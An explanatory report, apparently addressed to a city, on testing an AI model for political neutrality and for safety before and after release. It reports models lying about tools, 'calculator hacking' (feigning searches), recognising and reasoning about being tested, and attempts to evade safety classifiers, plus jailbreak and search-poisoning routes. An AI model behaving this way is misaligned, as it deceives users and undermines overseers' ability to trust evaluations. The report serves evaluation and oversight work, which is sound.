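Random token choice doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Amayuelas and colleagues had five of the models always choose the most probable token, differences within cells still made up 86.8% of the variance, compared with 87.3% for the same models at the normal setting. The genre, the aspect and the neutral word together explained only 6% of the variation within cells. Most of the rest seems to come from particular combinations of words, or from other effects that the study couldn't separate.

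Two tests that each use one prompt per topic could therefore disagree even if they used the same model and judge. The city should write many versions of each request and average the results.

The verdict can also depend on how many times a test repeats each prompt, particularly when a model sometimes refuses. The Stochastic Parrot asked GPT-6 Luna for a Republican and a Democratic version of an email to a neighbour, ten times each. The model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. If those are its usual rates, a tester who tried each version once would get the same outcome for both about a third of the time, and might conclude that the model treats them alike.

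### The judge

Amayuelas and colleagues also used their one-sided passages for a test of even-handedness modelled on Anthropic's. Three models judged the same 2,419 pairs with the same rubric. The even-handedness score ranged from 85.9% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge to 97.2% with GPT-5.4 mini. Changing only the judge therefore shifted the score by 11.3 points, nearly three times the rise in Anthropic's scores between April and October.

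Cohere's Command A was also biased towards its own work as a judge, rating its own pairs even-handed 12.9 points more often than the other two judges did on average. The study used Gemini for its main results because Gemini showed the least bias of this kind, but nobody checked Gemini's grades against those of human readers.

The judges did agree that treatment was more unequal on gender, immigration and climate change than on other topics, and they agreed on which side usually got more help. With Gemini as the judge, the 11 models were even-handed on 85.5% of pairs overall but on only 60% to 75% for those three topics. When a pair was unequal, the models gave more help to the side arguing for the policy in the prompt 11.5 times as often as to the side arguing against it. The side arguing for the policy isn't always the left-wing side.

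Changing the judge can also affect some models' scores more than others. In the appendix to its 2025 test, Anthropic reports that the Claude and GPT-5 judges differed most on Llama 4. A ranking of models by neutrality could therefore change with the judge, even if the models' answers stay the same. If the city wants to compare two assistants, it should at least grade both with the same judge.

### Developer interface and consumer product

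Many tests send prompts through a developer interface (API) rather than the company's app, so they may leave out any instructions, web search or user information that the app adds. Anthropic, for example, adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, and has found that such instructions can change Claude's answers substantially.

This difference matters for Convovo's result, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined the question that the same companies' models had usually answered through the API. OpenAI told TechCrunch that the API test didn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, which is a good reason not to apply the 97% to ChatGPT's users. But Parikh later used simple prompts to bypass the apps' restrictions and get them to recommend candidates, and the apps' choices largely matched the earlier ones. The refusals hid the lean without removing it,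 and if a company builds its own product on the API, as the city might, that product may not have those refusals.

The apps can also store information about their users, so two people may get different answers to the same question. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit of this effect by researchers at Princeton. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races in the last days before the midterms. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

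Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory. ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing changes, so the researchers subtracted that variation. For example, if an answer with memory and one without differed by 0.6 points on average, and two answers without memory differed by 0.5, memory would account for 0.1 points.

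The measured effect was about that size. Memory increased the difference by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Both effects were statistically significant but small. A shift of 0.1 points is equivalent to one answer in ten moving by one point.

Individual answers could still change by more than the average. For one Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, an answer scored 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, when it recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of the 576 answers about voting made such a recommendation, both with memory on. Most of the change seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

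These results are preliminary. The audit compared two settings of ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure the full difference between the app and the API. Even with memory off, a model can often see the user's name and approximate location. The city can avoid variation caused by memory by not letting its assistant remember earlier conversations.

### Bias as a share of what?

A rate of bias can look very small if most of the answers counted have nothing to do with politics. In 2025 OpenAI applied its five-axis test to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The company attributed the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

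Write *b* for the share of all responses that are biased and *q* for the share that are political. If every biased response is a political one, the rate of bias among political responses is *b*/*q*. With OpenAI's ceiling of 0.01% for *b*, the highest possible rates are:

| Political share of all responses | Highest rate of bias among political responses |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

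The political share can vary a lot over time. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that about 0.51% of a sample of Claude's consumer conversations involved elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai did, and about 10% touched on politics more broadly. These figures are for Claude, so they can't be used as *q* for ChatGPT in 2025, but they show that a company could report a rising overall rate of bias around an election even if its political answers hadn't changed.

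Bias may also be concentrated in a small part of the political traffic. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and slightly slanted prompts and a moderate amount on emotionally charged ones. If 1% of responses are political, 5% of those answer charged prompts, and all the biased responses are among that 5%, then up to 20% of responses to charged prompts could be biased. The true rates could be far below these upper limits. But the limits also depend on the judge, and they would double if it missed half of the biased responses.

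Almost everything residents ask the city's assistant is about a contested policy, so the relevant rate for the city is the one among political answers. OpenAI's figure for all responses gives very little information about that rate.

### What a neutrality claim has to specify

"Our assistant is neutral" is too vague to test. The city could instead claim:

> When residents ask the current website assistant for letters for and against the rent cap, in English or Spanish, trained readers will find the two letters equally helpful in at least 95% of pairs. If the assistant helps with one letter but refuses to help with the other, the pair counts as a failure.

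This claim specifies the product, the task, the languages, the judges and the treatment of refusals. The city would also have to publish the assistant's model version and instructions, the readers' rubric, and how it chose the requests. It should report English and Spanish separately, because a good result in English could hide a poor one in Spanish. The claim does not cover summaries of the hearing, which need a separate claim.

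A test can support the promised 95% pass rate only if it includes enough pairs. If the city tests 300 randomly chosen pairs in one language and 6 fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 4.3%, which is within the promised 5% limit. With only 36 pairs, it could be nearly 10% even if none fail.

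## What can tests before release say about safety in production?

Before releasing an assistant, a team can try to make it fail or estimate how often it will fail for its users. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the other. If a tester posing as a housing lawyer gets a city's assistant to tell tenants to stop paying rent, the city has found a weakness it can fix, but it still doesn't know how many residents will get such advice.

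### Finding failures and estimating their rate

In red teaming, or adversarial testing, testers drop the attempts that don't work and build on those that do, so their success rate depends largely on their skill and persistence. Automating the search doesn't change this. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated red teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is under an independently chosen mix of prompts.

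OpenAI's figures show that a model's test score can be a poor guide to how often it misbehaves in production. The company tests models on "challenging prompts", real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results alongside the rates in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed content on 16.9% of the challenging prompts about violence, but in only 13.7 of every 100,000 replies to users (0.0137%). On the prompts about non-violent crime the model scored 0.0%, yet it complied with such requests in 11.4 of every 100,000 real replies.

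Developers need evidence from both testing and monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers red teaming by outsiders and monitoring of the model's use inside the company. Monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This failure rate comes from real use, but the users were at an AI company, and their requests were probably nothing like a tenant's questions.

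To estimate a rate for its own assistant, the city needs a random sample of the requests that residents actually send.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose the city has such a sample of *n* requests, and the assistant handles every one safely. If the true failure rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

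$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons at a time when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of operations. Applied to an assistant, it gives these limits:

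| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the assistant could therefore still cause 1,000 failures in a million conversations. The true number might be far lower, but the tests can't show that.

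Even this limit holds only if the test questions resemble those residents ask, and questions written by staff may not. Repeating the same questions doesn't help much. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 answers, but only 30 independent examples of what residents ask. If some kinds of question reliably cause failures and none of them is among the 30, the upper limit on their share of residents' questions is still about 10%.

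The rule also assumes that every failure would be noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough a trial's detection methods were whenever the trial reports no harm. If a model judge misses a share *m* of the failures, the limit rises to 3/(*n*(1 − *m*)). For a judge that misses 40% of failures and flags none in 3,000 replies, the limit is 0.17%, or about 1,700 failures in a million conversations.

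### Replaying past conversations

A team that is replacing the model in an existing product already has a sample of real use. Deployment simulation replays past conversations with the new model to estimate how often it will misbehave. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
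2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the live product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

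If the city switched models in May, it could first test the new model on 5,000 questions from April. If five replies were harmful, the forecast rate of harmful replies would be 0.1%, with a plausible range of about 0.03% to 0.23%. The test would include questions from frightened tenants, so nobody would have to invent them. Before its first launch, the city has no such record, so it would need a small pilot with real residents.

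The replay tests only one reply from the new model. Any earlier replies in the conversation came from the old model, even if the new one would have led to a different conversation. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve results in preliminary experiments. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary chat, but the city should check whether it holds for its own assistant if residents often ask follow-up questions.

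### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about tools.

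The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but they produced the final version after the model's release because they had improved the simulation. They simulated the earlier releases retrospectively.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers could compare it with the challenging prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content. The real rate of these changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all tracked kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

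The gap on those 13 cases is partly due to the scoring. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses involved extremism, where every model scored 0.0% on the prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven times. On the 14 smaller changes, the prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight times.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

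| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all its forecasts. The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But its forecast rate for calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, was 21 times too low.

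Across 60 pairs of predicted and real rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Even a crude forecast would correlate strongly with the real rates, because misbehaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

In the main statistical test, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. A team most needs to know about large changes, but the team can't tell before release which rates will change.

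The simulation did better against the challenging prompts, giving closer forecasts than they did in 6 of 9 categories. The researchers don't count this as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the prompts' estimates after seeing the outcomes.

A team can make a simulation more useful by running the old model through it too. Williams and colleagues predicted whether rates would rise or fall by comparing the two models' simulated rates, so errors that affected both models largely cancelled out. Comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's real rate seems less reliable. For GPT-5.4, these rates differed by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in only five of them.

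The same model judge graded the simulations and produced all the "real" rates, so a forecast can match the "real" rate perfectly even if the judge's errors make both wrong.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of the simulated replies would have exposed it before release. That behaviour was fairly common, so the result does not show that an audit would catch rarer ones. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of any one unseen behaviour at about 0.0004%, but the researchers claimed a looser limit of about 0.003%. They assumed that the audit might overlook anything with fewer than ten occurrences and allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour.

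### Why forecasts go wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because users of the new model send different requests. Once the new model is in use, researchers can separate these causes by replaying its own recent conversations. Write *S*ₒ for the simulated rate on the old model's conversations, *S*ₙ for the simulated rate on the new model's conversations, and *R* for the real rate. Then

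$$\frac{S_o}{R} = \frac{S_o}{S_n} \times \frac{S_n}{R}$$

The ratio *S*ₒ/*S*ₙ reflects the change in requests, and *S*ₙ/*R* reflects the flaws in the environment. Suppose the city forecasts 20 harmful replies per 100,000 (*S*ₒ), gets 25 when it replays the new conversations (*S*ₙ), and finds 50 in real use (*R*). The forecast is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times the real rate, mainly because of the environment. The two errors can also cancel. If *S*ₒ had been 50, the ratios would have been 2 and 0.5, and the forecast would have matched the real rate by chance.

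For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. Their explanation is plausible, but measuring how much the fix helps would require another blind forecast.

The city could easily make this mistake. If the council amends the draft ordinance in May, a replay of April's questions has to use the version the new assistant will have, along with the live product's instructions, length limits and search settings.

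Changes in what people ask can also affect how often a model misbehaves. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in use than it changed when the next model arrived, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest testing with the most recent conversations. In the city's case, residents might ask in April what the cap would do and in June, after the vote, whether they can refuse an increase. The June questions give the model more opportunity to offer dangerous advice, and April's conversations contain few such questions.

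### Simulating tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the assistant can search the web, edit files or send messages. The web pages and files may have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. If the city's assistant could file complaints about landlords, a replay with working tools would file them again.

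Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used coding agents. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only versions of network services. When a command didn't depend on the outside world, the model could run it on the copied code.

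The researchers measured realism by having a separate model pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions also produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones, which is the more useful result because a simulation can fool a model and still give wrong failure rates. The sessions all came from one company's staff, and the researchers used only those with a complete record of the code, which most organisations won't have.

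### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't usually get a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where chance is 50%.

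In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) analysed five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecasts based on WildChat, a public chat dataset, and the real rates of misbehaviour. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with newer uses of the models, such as tools and longer tasks, than for the rest. This isn't surprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

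Auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Public conversations can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat, and GPT-5.4 judged which answers contained misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour. For those 11, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973. The WildChat ranking might reflect a general tendency to misbehave that also governs serious cases,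 or ordinary faults such as made-up facts might determine both rankings. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, so the city shouldn't assume that a model with a good ranking is safe in rare, severe cases.

WildChat would be a poor basis for estimating the rent-cap assistant's failure rate, because few of its users are likely to have asked about a local ordinance. The city would probably learn more from a few hundred questions asked in a pilot, even though the sample would be much smaller.

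### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Test results may not carry over to real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. "Evaluation awareness" can mean either a model's ability to recognise tests or its explicit reasoning that it is in one. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's ability to recognise tests by showing it complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or real use. They also had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

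| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoned that it was in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.84–76.0% |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | Within 2.6-fold of the real rate | Within 2.6-fold of the real rate |

GPT-5.2 can recognise the traditional tests almost perfectly when asked, but the classifications don't show that it noticed while working on them, or that noticing changed what it did. A model that recognises a mathematics exam may have no reason to answer differently. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py". Some of the 5.38% of real conversations that it misclassified came from students with homework and people trying out the model's abilities.

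*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) likewise examines whether models can distinguish tests from deployment and whether they tend to do so. A model's own reasoning is better evidence of this tendency than a classification made afterwards. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in such a test in up to 26.8% of samples. In these tests, the monitors were also more likely than in simulated deployments to judge that this awareness had affected the model's decisions.

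There is other evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes results. OpenAI researchers write that this awareness has already influenced tests of alignment. Anthropic explained that it didn't publish full results from three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often stated that they were tests and its behaviour there couldn't be trusted to represent what it would do in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

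A model may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, and that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words. Test results are therefore more reliable when the model's written reasoning shows no sign of awareness than when it shows many, but they could still be misleading about its behaviour in production.

A test that looks real can also give inaccurate results. GPT-5.4 mentioned being in a test 2.7 times per 100,000 replies in the simulation and 2.2 times in real use, but the simulation's estimate of calculator hacking was still off by a factor of 21.

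To check directly whether the test format changes the assistant's answers, the city could take 500 questions from residents, submit each one as written and again in the format of its test suite, and have readers grade the answers without knowing which format was used. If the assistant warned tenants about eviction more often in the test format, the suite would overstate its safety in production. The city would need more questions if the behaviour were rare.

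### Rare, severe failures

A random sample can easily miss a failure that is rare and severe. If something happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Estimating how often a rare failure happens takes more data than seeing it once. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million random samples.

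Testing a small set of prompts once each can miss rare failures too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Most of these answers were very unlikely in any single conversation, but a product with enough users will eventually produce some of them.

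Stratified sampling concentrates the tests where failures seem most likely, then corrects for having done so. The team divides requests into groups, measures the failure rate *p*ₕ in each, and weights it by the group's share *W*ₕ of real requests:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,p_h$$

Suppose residents ask a million questions a year, and 1% of them mention eviction or withholding rent. The city tests 3,000 questions from that group and 3,000 others:

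| Questions | Share of real use | Tested | Harmful replies | Rate in the group | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Eviction or withholding rent | 1% | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Everything else | 99% | 3,000 | 0 | At most 0.1% | At most 0.099% |

The estimate is 0.002%, or 20 harmful replies a year. A simple random sample of 6,000 would have included only about 60 questions on eviction or withholding rent, and would probably have turned up no harmful replies. But the tests can't rule out up to 990 harmful replies a year to the other questions. With a random sample of 6,000 and no failures, the limit would have been 500 for all questions together. Stratified sampling therefore gives the city a much better estimate of harm from the questions it expected to be dangerous, but a somewhat higher limit on harm from the rest.

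Concentrating tests works best when failures cluster. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that a few inputs caused most of the mistakes. In one problem about juggling balls, about 82% of errors by the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. A program that learned where failures occurred and sampled more heavily there needed up to 156 times fewer runs. Residents' questions don't come from a template with a known answer, so the city couldn't expect such a large reduction. OpenAI has described a method, LASER, that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose which conversations are most worth evaluating.

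Developers can also make a model fail on purpose and correct for it afterwards. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to create a less safe version, which produces harmful answers much more often. They then weight each harmful answer *x* to a request *c* by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i \mid c)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i)$$

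Here *k* is the number of samples, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a larger reduction in samples on one small model with a related technique. A city that rents a model through an API usually can't alter the model's internal activity, so the developer has to do this work.

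Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question in ways that look harmless could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An exact estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often the model will give harmful answers when thousands of residents ask the question in their own words.

Another approach extrapolates from the riskiest requests in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability *p* that each request produces a given behaviour, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, and they extend this line to rarer requests. As an invented example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing harmful advice, and the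 riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Extending the line gives about 5% for the riskiest in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. This is accurate enough to warn a developer, but not to certify a failure rate. The line used to make each forecast depends on only ten requests, and the method assumes later requests will come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

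A test can also give a precise probability for prompts that differ from those in production. Eshra and colleagues estimate the chance of extremely long or repetitive replies with as few as 200 runs, but they generate the prompts artificially. They describe the results as controlled comparisons between models, not estimates of how often such replies occur in deployment.

None of these methods covers situations missing from the requests it starts with. If the city starts letting its assistant send formal notices to landlords, last month's questions won't include requests to send one. Testers will have to invent those requests, including ones a malicious user might try, and the city will have to release the feature without a good estimate of how often it will fail.

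## What can be learned only after release?

Once residents are using the city's assistant, staff can count its failures on real requests instead of forecasting them. They also have to keep counting, because the product, its users and the facts it describes keep changing after the last test.

### How the released system differs from the tested one

The mix of requests can shift within weeks. The share of Claude conversations in the United States about elections or voting rose about tenfold between a week in early autumn and Election Day. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), only about 0.01% of conversations in the earlier week asked whom or what to vote for, so a test built from that week would have contained almost no such requests. Anthropic later found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures than in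 better-known contests. A local rent cap is that kind of issue, so the assistant may be asked "should I support this?" far more often than a general test would suggest.

The facts can change too. Claude's training data ended in April, so it didn't include the new dates when France called a snap election in 2024. In response, Anthropic changed the model's standing instructions and added a banner about the limits of its knowledge. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that voting procedures differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. The city has the same problem whenever the council amends the draft ordinance.

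A team that rents its model may also get a different one without knowing it. Commey warns that providers sometimes update models without changing the version number. Features built around the model change too. During States United's study of voter questions, *AI and Elections*, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for some queries and returned only lists of links. The change began around 2 February 2026 and seemed to affect election queries more than others.

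People adapt to a released system, sometimes with bad intentions. ISD's earlier research describes groups that try to influence chatbots by targeting topics with few authoritative sources. If the city let its assistant search the web, a landlords' or tenants' group could publish pages about the cap for the assistant to find. Residents may also learn to get around its refusals, for example by asking for a story about a tenant who stops paying rent.

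### The dispute over voting answers

An outside test from October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which system a test has measured. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to question seven AI products about 63 close races, using the exact wording of popular Google searches. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's voting answers had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

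NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that part of the test used the company's developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface. Meta had similarly complained in 2024 that an election test didn't mirror what people typically experience with a chatbot (Fortune, 2024).

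Anthropic's objection is plausible because the products differ. On Claude.ai, questions about registration or polling places bring up a banner that links to a nonpartisan voting guide. Web search matters even more, because a model without it would have had to answer from older training data. In Anthropic's tests that April, its models searched the web for 92% to 95% of questions about the midterms. But the nonprofit's results from the web version are direct evidence against the objection, provided that it asked enough of the same questions in both places. The banner also doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer, although some voters would click through and find the right one.

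Before release, two Claude models had responded appropriately to 99.8% and 100% of 600 election prompts. These scores are consistent with the October result because Anthropic's test measured whether the models declined harmful requests and helped with legitimate ones, and a model can do both every time while giving the wrong deadline.

ChatGPT changed during the test. On 20 October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that voting information compiled with election officials was now available in ChatGPT. An average for October could therefore combine answers from before and after the change. Microsoft told NPR that it had also improved Copilot's election answers.

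The city would build on a developer interface, so results from that interface may be more relevant to it. Its residents wouldn't see a banner like Claude.ai's unless the city made one. The city should also test each language separately, since 32% of the Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a small share of users and extends it to the rest only if it does well. Suppose the assistant answers a million questions a year, or about 2,700 a day, and the city gives an update to a random 5% of residents for a week, who receive about 950 replies. An update that causes a harmful reply once in 100 questions should produce nine or ten during that week, but one that does so once in 10,000 has only a 9% chance of producing any.

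The residents still using the old version serve as a comparison. If more people ask about eviction that week, the increase will appear in both groups, whereas a fault in the update will appear only among those using the new version. This works best when the city assigns residents at random, because volunteers may be more confident with technology than a tenant who has just received an eviction notice.

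Releasing a model in stages limits how many people a failure can reach, but somebody still has to notice the failure. The next table shows how long it takes, on average, to find the first harmful reply with each of four methods. The detector, a program that flags suspect replies, is assumed to catch 95% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 1% of the others.

| Method | Harm in 1 of 100 replies | Harm in 1 of 10,000 replies |
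|---|---:|---:|
| Staff read every reply in the 5% stage | Under a day | About 10 weeks |
| Staff read 200 random replies a week | 3 or 4 days | Nearly a year |
| Detector scans every reply | About an hour | About 4 days, with some 100 false alarms |
| One in 50 affected residents complains | About 2 days | About 6 months |

Reading random samples is slow, but it lets the city estimate the overall failure rate and can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. Readers catch only the errors they can recognise, so someone who hasn't studied the ordinance may miss a wrong start date.

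Complaints can reveal what happened after the conversation. A tenant can report that a landlord served notice, which the transcript wouldn't show. But a resident who gets a plausible wrong date has no reason to complain until it causes trouble. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain, so the city can't use it to calculate a failure rate.

### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

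A detector can scan every reply within seconds, but it finds only the kinds of harm it was built to recognise, and even a good one produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of a year's million replies are harmful:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

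Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about one in 106. With π for the share of replies that are harmful, *m* for the miss rate and *a* for the false alarm rate, the chance that a flagged reply is harmful is

$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m)+(1-\pi)a} = \frac{0.000095}{0.000095+0.009999} \approx 0.94\%$$

Catching all 100 harmful replies would raise the share of flagged replies that are harmful to only about 1%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 8.7%. Harms can be rarer in practice than in this example. In Anthropic's October analysis, requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, or 20 in a million.

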